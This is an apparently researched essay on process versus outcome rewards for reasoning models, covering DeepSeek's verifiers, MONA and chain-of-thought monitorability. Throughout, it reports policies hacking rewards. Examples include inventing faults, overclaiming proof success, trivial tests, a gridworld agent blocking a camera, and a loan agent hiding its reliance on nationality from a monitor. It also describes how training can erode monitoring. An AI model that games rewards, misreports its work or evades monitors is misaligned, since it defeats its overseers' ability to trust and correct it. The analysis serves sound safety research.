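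DeepSeek did use a model to compare answers with known ones, but to filter training data rather than to compute rewards. Between R1's two rounds of reinforcement learning, the team built a supervised dataset from the policy's own solutions and kept only the correct ones. When no rule could decide whether an answer was correct, DeepSeek-V3 judged it against the question and the reference answer. DeepSeek instructed it to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The judge's mistakes could enter the dataset, but because it filtered the data only once, the policy could not learn to exploit them over thousands of updates.

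### Where the rules run out

No program can check whether a short story is good, so the team trained the helpfulness reward model on preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled. The team kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winning and losing responses so the model would not learn to prefer long answers.

Policies still hacked the helpfulness reward. In one published run, it kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The team therefore used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second round.

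That short final stage seems to have worked. During it, R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME accuracy stayed about the same, at 78.1% before and 79.8% after. Some of the improvement on the open-ended tests may come from learning what such graders score highly, because GPT-4 graded both tests and the team had collected its preference labels with ArenaHard's prompt format. Still, DeepSeek trained on a learned reward that it knew to be hackable and stopped early, much as researchers who train on PRMs keep the last checkpoint before collapse.

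For tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, the team relied on supervised data from human annotators and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of updates. It calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge and hopes a robust reward model will address it. The team also did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take so long to run.

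Other developers took a similar route. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the open project Open-Reasoner-Zero alongside R1 as models that reason well without process-level supervision. These models all date from early 2025, so the list does not show what their developers reward now. The paper also lists Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it cites a 2023 Anthropic announcement that predates the model and so cannot establish what Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, rewarded in training.

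### A learned verifier for proofs

DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training set because the team found their correctness hard to determine. It returned to them late in 2025 with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to judge whole proofs and then used it as the reward for a policy that writes them. They went beyond checking final answers, they write, because a policy can reach a right answer through bad logic or luck, and because many theorems have no final answer to check.

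The researchers collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. A DeepSeek reasoning model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps earned 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw earned 0. The verifier learned to write an analysis of a proof's faults and then give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

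This reward had a loophole. A verifier could invent a fault in a flawed proof, give the right score and collect full marks. Shao and colleagues closed it with a second model, the meta-verifier, which reads the verifier's analysis and judges whether the faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians labelled the data for this model too. The verifier's reward then became

reward = format × closeness of the score × quality of the analysis

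so an invented fault now costs the verifier part of its reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier measured that quality, however, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning what this particular model accepts.

### Paying the policy to admit its mistakes

Shao and colleagues found that a policy asked to write a proof and assess it in one go usually claimed success, even when the verifier easily found flaws. They made the self-assessment part of the reward. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the score the policy gives itself, and m the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. A response in the right format earns

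R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The table gives the reward when m is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a proof is either fully right, with probability p, or worthless. The policy earns p on average if it claims a perfect score and 0.24 + 0.52p if it admits failure. These are equal at p = 0.5, so the policy earns more by claiming success whenever the proof is more likely right than wrong. Mathematicians would want a stronger incentive to be honest, though the verifier's judgement of the proof itself still supplies most of the reward.

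The formula also changes what the policy learns when every attempt in a group fails. Under an answer check it would learn nothing, but here the rewards can range from 0 to 0.24, depending on how honestly each response describes its own failure. Since GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even these small differences produce advantages of the usual size. On problems it cannot solve, the policy is therefore trained strongly towards accurate self-criticism and only indirectly towards better proofs.

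### Keeping the verifier ahead of the policy

As the policy improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. Shao and colleagues responded by using more compute for checking. They generate n analyses of each new proof. The meta-verifier makes m reviews of each analysis that reports a fault, and the majority decides whether the fault is real. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, that score becomes the proof's label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The researchers discard the ambiguous cases or send them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

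Repeated checking works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If a single analysis catches a flaw 10% of the time, eight independent analyses all miss it 43% of the time, and 64 all miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a kind of flaw, no number of analyses will reveal it, and the procedure will label the proof correct and train the next verifier on that label. A policy trained against the verifier can also gain the most reward from flaws of this kind.

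In each round, DeepSeek trained the verifier first and then started the proof-writing policy from the verifier's weights. The R1 team had cited this kind of retraining as a reason to avoid neural reward models, but DeepSeek evidently found it worthwhile for problems with no final answer to check.

Mathematicians graded the final model's best proofs from three contests. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it fully solved four of six and earned partial credit on a fifth. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human entrant scored 90.

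These scores also depended on an extensive search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each one, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, with 512 new proofs per round. Shao and colleagues also compared their model's single attempts with those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their model scored higher in every branch of mathematics they tested. But their own verifier graded the proofs, and their model had trained on that verifier's scores.

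The contest results meet half of the standard for a robust reward, because people confirmed that optimising against the verifier had produced correct proofs. The researchers did not report how closely the verifier's scores tracked expert scores during training, or how well the same policy would have done without the verifier.

### Whether a proof verifier is a PRM under another name

DeepSeek's verifier gives one score to a whole proof, so it is not a PRM in the usual sense. But its instructions require it to explain whether each key step is accurate, and the meta-verifier checks those explanations. Judgements about steps therefore determine the reward, even though the policy never receives them separately during training. The best version of ScalePRM also checked every step and then gave a single reward of 1 or 0.

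This design avoids several problems with PRMs. Nobody has to define a step, because the verifier decides which passages to examine. Mathematicians can label a proof as a whole, which is easier than marking every line. The reward cannot keep growing as a proof gets longer, because the score never exceeds 1. Under the scoring rules, a response that does not address the problem, such as a blank page, scores 0 for the proof.

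Scoring a whole proof assigns credit less precisely than scoring each step, because all of the proof's tokens share one reward, as they do under an answer check. The verifier's written analysis locates any errors it finds, and the model uses such analyses to revise its proofs when it searches for a solution, but GRPO uses only the verifier's score. A verifier that writes good analyses could in principle also score individual steps, but Shao and colleagues do not test whether that would help.

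### Rubrics

A rubric extends the same idea to tasks that are not mathematical. It lists criteria, and a judge model scores how well a response meets each one. For an essay on the causes of a war, a rubric might give three points for covering the main causes, two for dated evidence and one for addressing a rival explanation. DeepSeek's proof verifier uses one short rubric for every problem.

Compared with a preference model such as R1's, a rubric makes it easier to see why a response scored well and to correct a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. But the judge is still a learned model, and the criteria can miss what matters. The essay could earn all six points by mentioning each item in a sentence without explaining any of them. Adding up the points also resembles adding up step scores, except that the total has a maximum.

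### A statistical argument for outcome rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that step rewards offer little statistical advantage. They compare two datasets of the same solutions, one with the true reward for every step and the other with only each solution's total reward.

Someone with only the totals can fit a step-reward function whose sums match them as closely as possible, then train a policy on the fitted step rewards. The main theorem limits the error this causes. For any policy, the fitted rewards misjudge its expected return by at most roughly

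H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions and |R| the number of reward functions under consideration. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. C measures coverage, meaning the largest ratio, over all steps, between how often the policy takes a step and how often that step occurs in the data. Methods that learn from true step rewards also need an amount of data proportional to C, so Jia and colleagues conclude that totals are about as good, apart from the factors of H.

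The result is surprising because errors in a sum can cancel. A fitted function might overrate a first step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3 and still match the total. The proof relies on many solutions passing through the same intermediate state. If another solution reaches that state by a first step the function rates correctly, then takes the same next step, its total will be off by 0.3, exposing the error. Errors can still cancel only if every common route to a state has about the same error, and then they do no harm when a new policy mixes the routes.

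Language models hardly ever reach the same state by two routes, because their state is the entire text so far. In discussing preference training, Jia and colleagues note that coverage then has to hold for complete solutions. This requirement becomes severe as solutions get longer. If a policy is 10% more likely than the data's policy to take each step of a solution, it is about 2.6 times as likely to write the whole solution when there are ten steps, and about 13,800 times as likely when there are a hundred. C grows in the same way for step labels, so the theorem's guarantees for the two kinds of data remain comparable, but for long solutions neither may be of practical use.

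The coverage assumption is also hard to satisfy when rewards are sparse, which is the situation that makes people want PRMs. If the data's policy solves a problem 0.2% of the time and a good policy would solve it half the time, C is at least 250. If the data contain no successes, the totals are all zero and the theorem doesn't help. For a given accuracy, the amount of data in the bound also grows with the cube of H, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could remove the factors of H.

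The theorem also concerns step rewards that add up to the outcome, and validity labels don't. A solution that reaches the right number through a false step has a perfect outcome but a bad step label, so the label contains information that no amount of outcome data would reveal.

### Advantages as step rewards

Jia and colleagues also study PRMs built from rollouts. They prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the step reward without changing which policy is best. Here, a step's advantage is the progress score defined earlier, the change in the success rate. They also prove that using the success rate itself, as rollout labels do, can lead to a worse policy.

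For example, suppose a policy starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem and has two routes. The safe route succeeds 80% of the time. The difficult route always succeeds if the policy takes the right three steps, but the policy that supplies the rollouts seldom finds the second or third.

| Route | Success rate after each step | Sum of success rates | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
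| Difficult, always succeeds | 0.1, 0.2, 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Adding up the estimated success rate at each step favours a safe route that looks promising for longer over the route that works. Rewarding each step's advantage, meaning the change in success rate, avoids this because the changes add up to the final success rate minus the starting one. But this is guaranteed to favour the route that works only if the estimated advantages are accurate wherever a policy might go, and policies have hacked PRMs where the scores were wrong.

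### Judging steps without training on step labels

Feng and colleagues make an empirical case against PRMs. They compared purpose-built PRMs with models never trained on step labels at finding the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

| Model | Parameters | Trained on step labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 32 billion | No | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | No | 83.5 |
| Qwen's larger PRM | 72 billion | Yes | 78.3 |
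| R1 distilled into a Qwen model | 32 billion | No | 76.7 |
| Qwen's smaller PRM | 7 billion | Yes | 73.5 |
| R1 distilled into a Qwen model | 7 billion | No | 53.0 |

QwQ-32B beats a PRM more than twice its size, which supports the claim that outcome training teaches a model to judge steps. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the PRM leads by 20 points. The distilled models learned from R1's solutions and had no outcome training of their own, so this comparison tests outcome training only indirectly, but a small PRM still has an advantage over a small general model. It also needs much less compute, since Qwen's PRM produces a score without writing out its reasoning.

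In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with only an answer check as the reward and tracked its ability to judge reasoning steps on ProcessBench. Both accuracy and step-judging improved, and on MATH and GSM8K the step-judging score rose sharply in the first 80 updates, ahead of accuracy. They started from the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of the early jump may come from learning to give a verdict in a usable form.

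They also found that models judge solutions better on problems they can solve themselves. R1 correctly judged 82% of solutions to problems it could solve and 69% of solutions to problems it could not. This is limited evidence that the ability to solve a problem helps a model judge solutions to it, because a hard problem makes both tasks harder. R1's 69% also suggests that judging depends only partly on that ability.

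Feng and colleagues then tried PRMs as selectors for strong models. With 64 candidate answers from QwQ-32B, the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored the same as a majority vote on all three contests. Letting QwQ-32B judge its own answers gained one problem on each of the two AIME exams and none on the Chinese contest. These results show that strong reasoning models get little from current PRMs in selection. Feng and colleagues did not train a policy on a PRM, so it remains open whether such models would gain from one in training.

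### Self-judgement on hard problems

The same work shows a risk in using these models as their own reward. Feng and colleagues counted how many of its 64 solutions to each hard problem a model accepted as correct, and how many of those were correct. On one problem from the Chinese contest, QwQ-32B accepted 55 solutions, of which 2 were correct, and R1 accepted 39, of which 10 were correct. They conclude that R1 judges its own solutions more reliably.

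The counts don't support that conclusion, because R1 had more correct solutions to choose from. On this problem, 19 of its 64 solutions (30%) were correct, so choosing at random would have done better than the 26% it achieved by judging them. Adding up the published counts over all the hard problems gives a fairer comparison.

| Judge of its own solutions | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that were right |
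|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 6 of 18 (33%) | 168 of 750 (22%) | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 of 107 (35%) | 165 of 789 (21%) | 18% |

The two models are about equally bad at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Training either one on its own judgments would mostly reinforce wrong solutions to these problems.

This helps reconcile Feng and colleagues' findings with those of Shao and colleagues, who report that training on final answers does not naturally teach a model to verify proofs, and that such models often accept proofs with obvious flaws. ProcessBench solutions came from 2024 models that made relatively plain mistakes, whereas a model's own failed attempts at a hard problem contain the mistakes it is least able to detect. Outcome training seems to produce good judges of weaker models' work, which would make them a cheap source of step labels for a smaller PRM. But to supervise a policy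 as strong as itself, a judge appears to need training in verification, as DeepSeek gave its proof verifier.

### When the outcome check is wrong

Outcome rewards have errors of their own, and a low error rate can still do a lot of damage. Let p be the chance that the policy solves a problem properly, and f the chance that a bad solution passes the check anyway. If every proper solution passes, the share of rewarded solutions that are bad is

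f × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − p) + p)

The table shows this share for three values of f. A blind guess passes 0.1% of the time on an AIME problem, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and 25% of the time on a question with four options.

| Chance of a proper solution | f = 0.1% | f = 2% | f = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 15% | 69% |
| 2% | 5% | 49% | 92% |
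| 0.2% | 33% | 91% | 99% |

The final-answer check is least reliable on the hardest problems, where sound solutions are rare. About a quarter of R1's reasoning questions were multiple choice, with four to eight options each. Sixteen random guesses among four options include at least one right answer 99% of the time, so GRPO nearly always has a correct answer to reinforce, even if the policy cannot solve the problem.

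ProcessBench's annotators found that solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer through bad arguments, though some of the errors they marked were probably minor or later corrected.

Tests for code can let bad programs through as well. For some of R1's early supervised data, DeepSeek needed tests for 7,655 contest problems whose official tests were not public. A model wrote programs to generate test inputs, and the team removed any test that correct submissions failed, then kept tests that caught known wrong submissions. This filter is sensible, but it selects tests that catch mistakes contestants had already made, and a policy might write a program that fails in a new way. The team gives no estimate of how many wrong programs still pass.

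Policies can also hack a verifiable reward. One of Cheng and colleagues' policies did so with repetitive solutions that passed the answer check. A learned verifier gives policies more opportunities to hack the reward.

These errors suggest using a PRM to reject bad arguments among the solutions that pass the answer check, which even a reliable-looking check cannot do. Suppose p and f are both 2%, so about half of the rewarded solutions are bad. A PRM that rejects 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones would cut the bad share from 49% to 18%. Tan and colleagues' PAPO works on this principle, but its judge assesses whole solutions. The PRM would score only solutions that had passed the check, so a blank page or an empty promise could not earn any reward from it. A policy could still learn to write persuasive but invalid arguments for answers it had guessed.

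## Whether a model's reasoning should be graded at all

A PRM that judged every step correctly and that no policy could fool would answer DeepSeek's second and third objections. Training on it would still reward a policy for the content of its reasoning. Many AI developers want to avoid rewarding that text because they read it to find out what a model is doing. So even a flawless PRM might be the wrong reward for a model's private reasoning, though a flawed one might be acceptable for grading a finished solution.

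### Fewer wrong steps behind right answers

The case for grading reasoning starts with an early comparison from DeepMind. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K in several ways and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a right answer in which human raters found at least one wrong step. For example, one problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

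The researchers trained on outcomes by repeatedly sampling solutions and fine-tuning the model on those with right answers. They supervised the process by fine-tuning the model on the dataset's human-written worked solutions. They also trained two reward models, a PRM trained on human step labels and an outcome-trained model that predicted after each step whether the final answer would be right. For each test problem, they sampled 96 solutions from the policy and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

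| Training | Chosen by | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Right answers only | Outcome-trained model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on the outcome-trained model | Outcome-trained model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
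| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on the PRM | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The first two rows have nearly the same final-answer error, but the model trained only on right answers made mistakes in almost twice as many of its right-answer solutions. The trace figures are rough because the raters often disagreed. The second row's trace error is 4.8% if both raters had to find an error and 18.0% if one was enough.

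The results favour sound reasoning more clearly than they favour PRMs. Reinforcement learning on the outcome-trained reward model did as well as reinforcement learning on the PRM. When the policy wrote its most likely answer, with no selection, final-answer error was 34.4% after training on the PRM, 31.2% after training on the outcome-trained reward model and 35.0% after training on right answers. The outcome-trained reward model's predictions matched human step labels on 85% of steps and its own training labels on only 77%, probably because recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer.

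The PRM also faced far less optimization pressure than it would over hundreds of GRPO updates. At each step, the policy proposed 96 continuations and the PRM picked one. The policy then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. This process ran for at most five rounds.

### Approving each step

Another argument for grading steps is that outcome rewards can encourage manipulation over long tasks. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, a later change in their preferences does not raise the reward for the action that caused it.

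Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed to earn an undeserved reward and neither suffices alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each step with the rewards that follow it. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the quantity that step i is trained to raise is

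ordinary reinforcement learning: r_i + r_(i+1) + … + r_T

MONA: r_i + approval_i

where approval_i is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the result, of how much the step helps the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training rewards only those whose steps look useful to the overseer.

The researchers compared the two methods in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

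- In a programming task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a problem and then code to pass them. A judge model scored whether the tests were correct but ignored how much they covered. Ordinary training led the agent to write correct but trivial tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward and did better on held-out tests.
- In a loan task, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision, while cash flow agreed with it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. After ordinary training the agent's decisions still depended on nationality, though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The MONA agent's decisions did not, and it scored about as well as an agent can without that information.
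- In a grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw this happen. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in a second box. The MONA agent did not.

Only the first two environments involve language models, and they last two steps each. The researchers also prompted the programming agent to be a bad programmer so that it had something to learn. The experiments demonstrate how the problem can arise, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

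MONA reduces an agent's capability because the agent cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. They recommend more monitoring rather than MONA for today's systems, and present MONA as preparation for much stronger ones.

The method also restricts which PRMs can supply the approval, because approval must not depend on what happens after the step. This excludes PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels such as Math-Shepherd's. The researchers tested a similar signal in the loan task by letting a frozen model finish each episode and using the result as the approval. The agent's decisions came to depend on nationality again. A PRM trained on rollouts in advance is less direct, but it predicts the same quantity.

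A PRM that scores only validity is also a poor source of approval, since it can rate a bland, correct remark above a necessary but risky calculation. The overseer has to judge usefulness, but agreement on usefulness was barely above chance in the earlier audit of search agents. The grid-world results are somewhat reassuring because noisy approval still worked when the agent could also plan a few steps ahead.

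MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Several of the failures PRMs have produced so far, such as the blank page and the single empty sentence, are of this kind. Step approval therefore defends against multi-step hacks, which may become a greater danger as tasks get longer, but a PRM would still need separate protection against the single-step hacks that policies already use.

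### Reasoning that developers want to read

Models such as R1 write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that monitors that read the chain of thought outperform those that see only actions, and that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, calls this monitorability a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

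Grading a model's reasoning puts the ability to monitor it at risk, because training against reasoning text can make the text less revealing. Farquhar and colleagues advise against combining a monitor-like reward with ordinary reinforcement learning unless the developer can accept that result.

Supporters of process supervision also value its readability. Uesato and colleagues argue that it selects steps people can understand, whereas outcome training may settle on strategies they cannot. But a clear, valid argument can differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, and the same researchers caution that written reasoning need not represent what happens inside the network. A PRM rewards the quality of the argument, which matters more to a student reading a worked solution. Monitoring requires an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, including any bad plans, and that record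 matters more to a developer deciding whether to trust an agent.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its practices is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes them as initial. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, takes a similar view in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), which holds that reasoning must stay legible so that developers would notice a model trying to subvert them.

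Developers have accidentally broken the rule against grading chains of thought. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chains of thought of some of its models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expected that enough optimization pressure on chains of thought would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research concluded in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

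Anthropic had similar accidents. PulseAugur's *Anthropic accidentally trained Claude models against their own reasoning processes*, a short aggregator item, lists Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 among the affected models and reports that one incident affected about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorability, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood also worries that later models trained on these models' reasoning could inherit any damage.

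OpenAI's finding suggests that some exposure of a model's reasoning to grading is tolerable, but it is weak evidence about PRMs. A PRM trained to score reasoning would score every step of every solution it was applied to, which is probably much stronger pressure than accidental grading in part of a run.

PRM training can also change how much reasoning a model writes. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Step-GRPO made its policy's solutions much shorter. Its developers counted this as an efficiency gain, but their published results do not measure monitorability.

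Leaving reasoning ungraded does not guarantee that it stays informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability, how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better pretraining and some changes of architecture improved models' unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over the chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, already reported a decline in monitorability from earlier models, as the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* notes.

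These trends support arguments both for and against grading. If chains of thought will stop being useful for monitoring anyway, grading them does less harm. But while they remain useful, a developer who relies on them has good reason not to put avoidable pressure on them, especially when PRMs have so far delivered only modest gains in accuracy.

### Grading only the solution or the actions

A possible compromise is to grade only what the model produces from its private reasoning, either a written solution or an agent's actions. A written solution suits a PRM better than raw reasoning because it is shorter, its steps are easier to separate, and it seldom includes claims that are later retracted, so the first-error convention causes fewer problems.

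A PRM's scores can still affect a model's reasoning when that reasoning is hidden from the PRM. Suppose a model reasons privately and then writes three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The table shows the credit each part of the text gets from the PRM under two rules.

| Part of the text | Credit includes later scores | Own score only |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning | 2.0 | 0 |
| Step 1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
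| Step 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Step 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, the reasoning receives the largest credit even though the PRM never read it. Ordinary GRPO also spreads a solution's reward over all the tokens, including the reasoning. This puts only indirect pressure on the reasoning, as an answer check does, because rewording it doesn't raise the reward unless the solution improves. The last column removes that pressure, but then the PRM can only train the policy to write better solutions from the same thoughts. Even then, the reasoning may change somewhat, because one network writes both parts.

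The compromise permits any PRM that scores the steps of the written solution, whether its labels come from people, a judge model or formal checks. It also permits whole-proof verifiers and methods that limit a PRM's influence, such as using it only when every answer fails or only to rank solutions with the same outcome. Those methods change how training uses the scores, not which text the PRM reads. PRIME's token rewards would need to be restricted to the solution. The compromise excludes PRMs that score lines of the chain of thought and rewards that penalise redundant steps within it.

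Grading only the written solution loses part of the original appeal of PRMs. A policy that fails a hard problem usually goes wrong in its reasoning, and the written solution may only repeat the mistake or leave out the passage where it occurred. A PRM could still tell a nearly sound solution from a worthless one, which helps when every answer in a group is wrong, but it could not assign credit to the part of the reasoning that mattered. The existing experiments do not show how large this loss is, because none compares grading one model's private reasoning with grading only its written solution. Most used Qwen2.5 policies that write out their solutions directly, so the PRMs scored all of the policies' reasoning.

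Most of the argument for step approval still holds for agents if only their outputs are graded and their private reasoning is not. In MONA's two language-model environments, each step was a whole turn in which the agent produced tests, code, a rewritten application or a decision. An overseer could approve these without reading the agent's private reasoning. A PRM that treats an agent's thought, action and result as one step would have to exclude the thought from grading. Farquhar and colleagues also allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer approves it, though they warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. That explanation would also be graded, but it is separate from the private reasoning.

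Graders limited to actions will miss some misbehaviour that the reasoning would have exposed, but the developer can still use the reasoning to decide when to stop a run. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend a live monitor that can alert staff and pause training. However, routinely dropping the episodes that a monitor flags and training on the rest would indirectly grade the reasoning.
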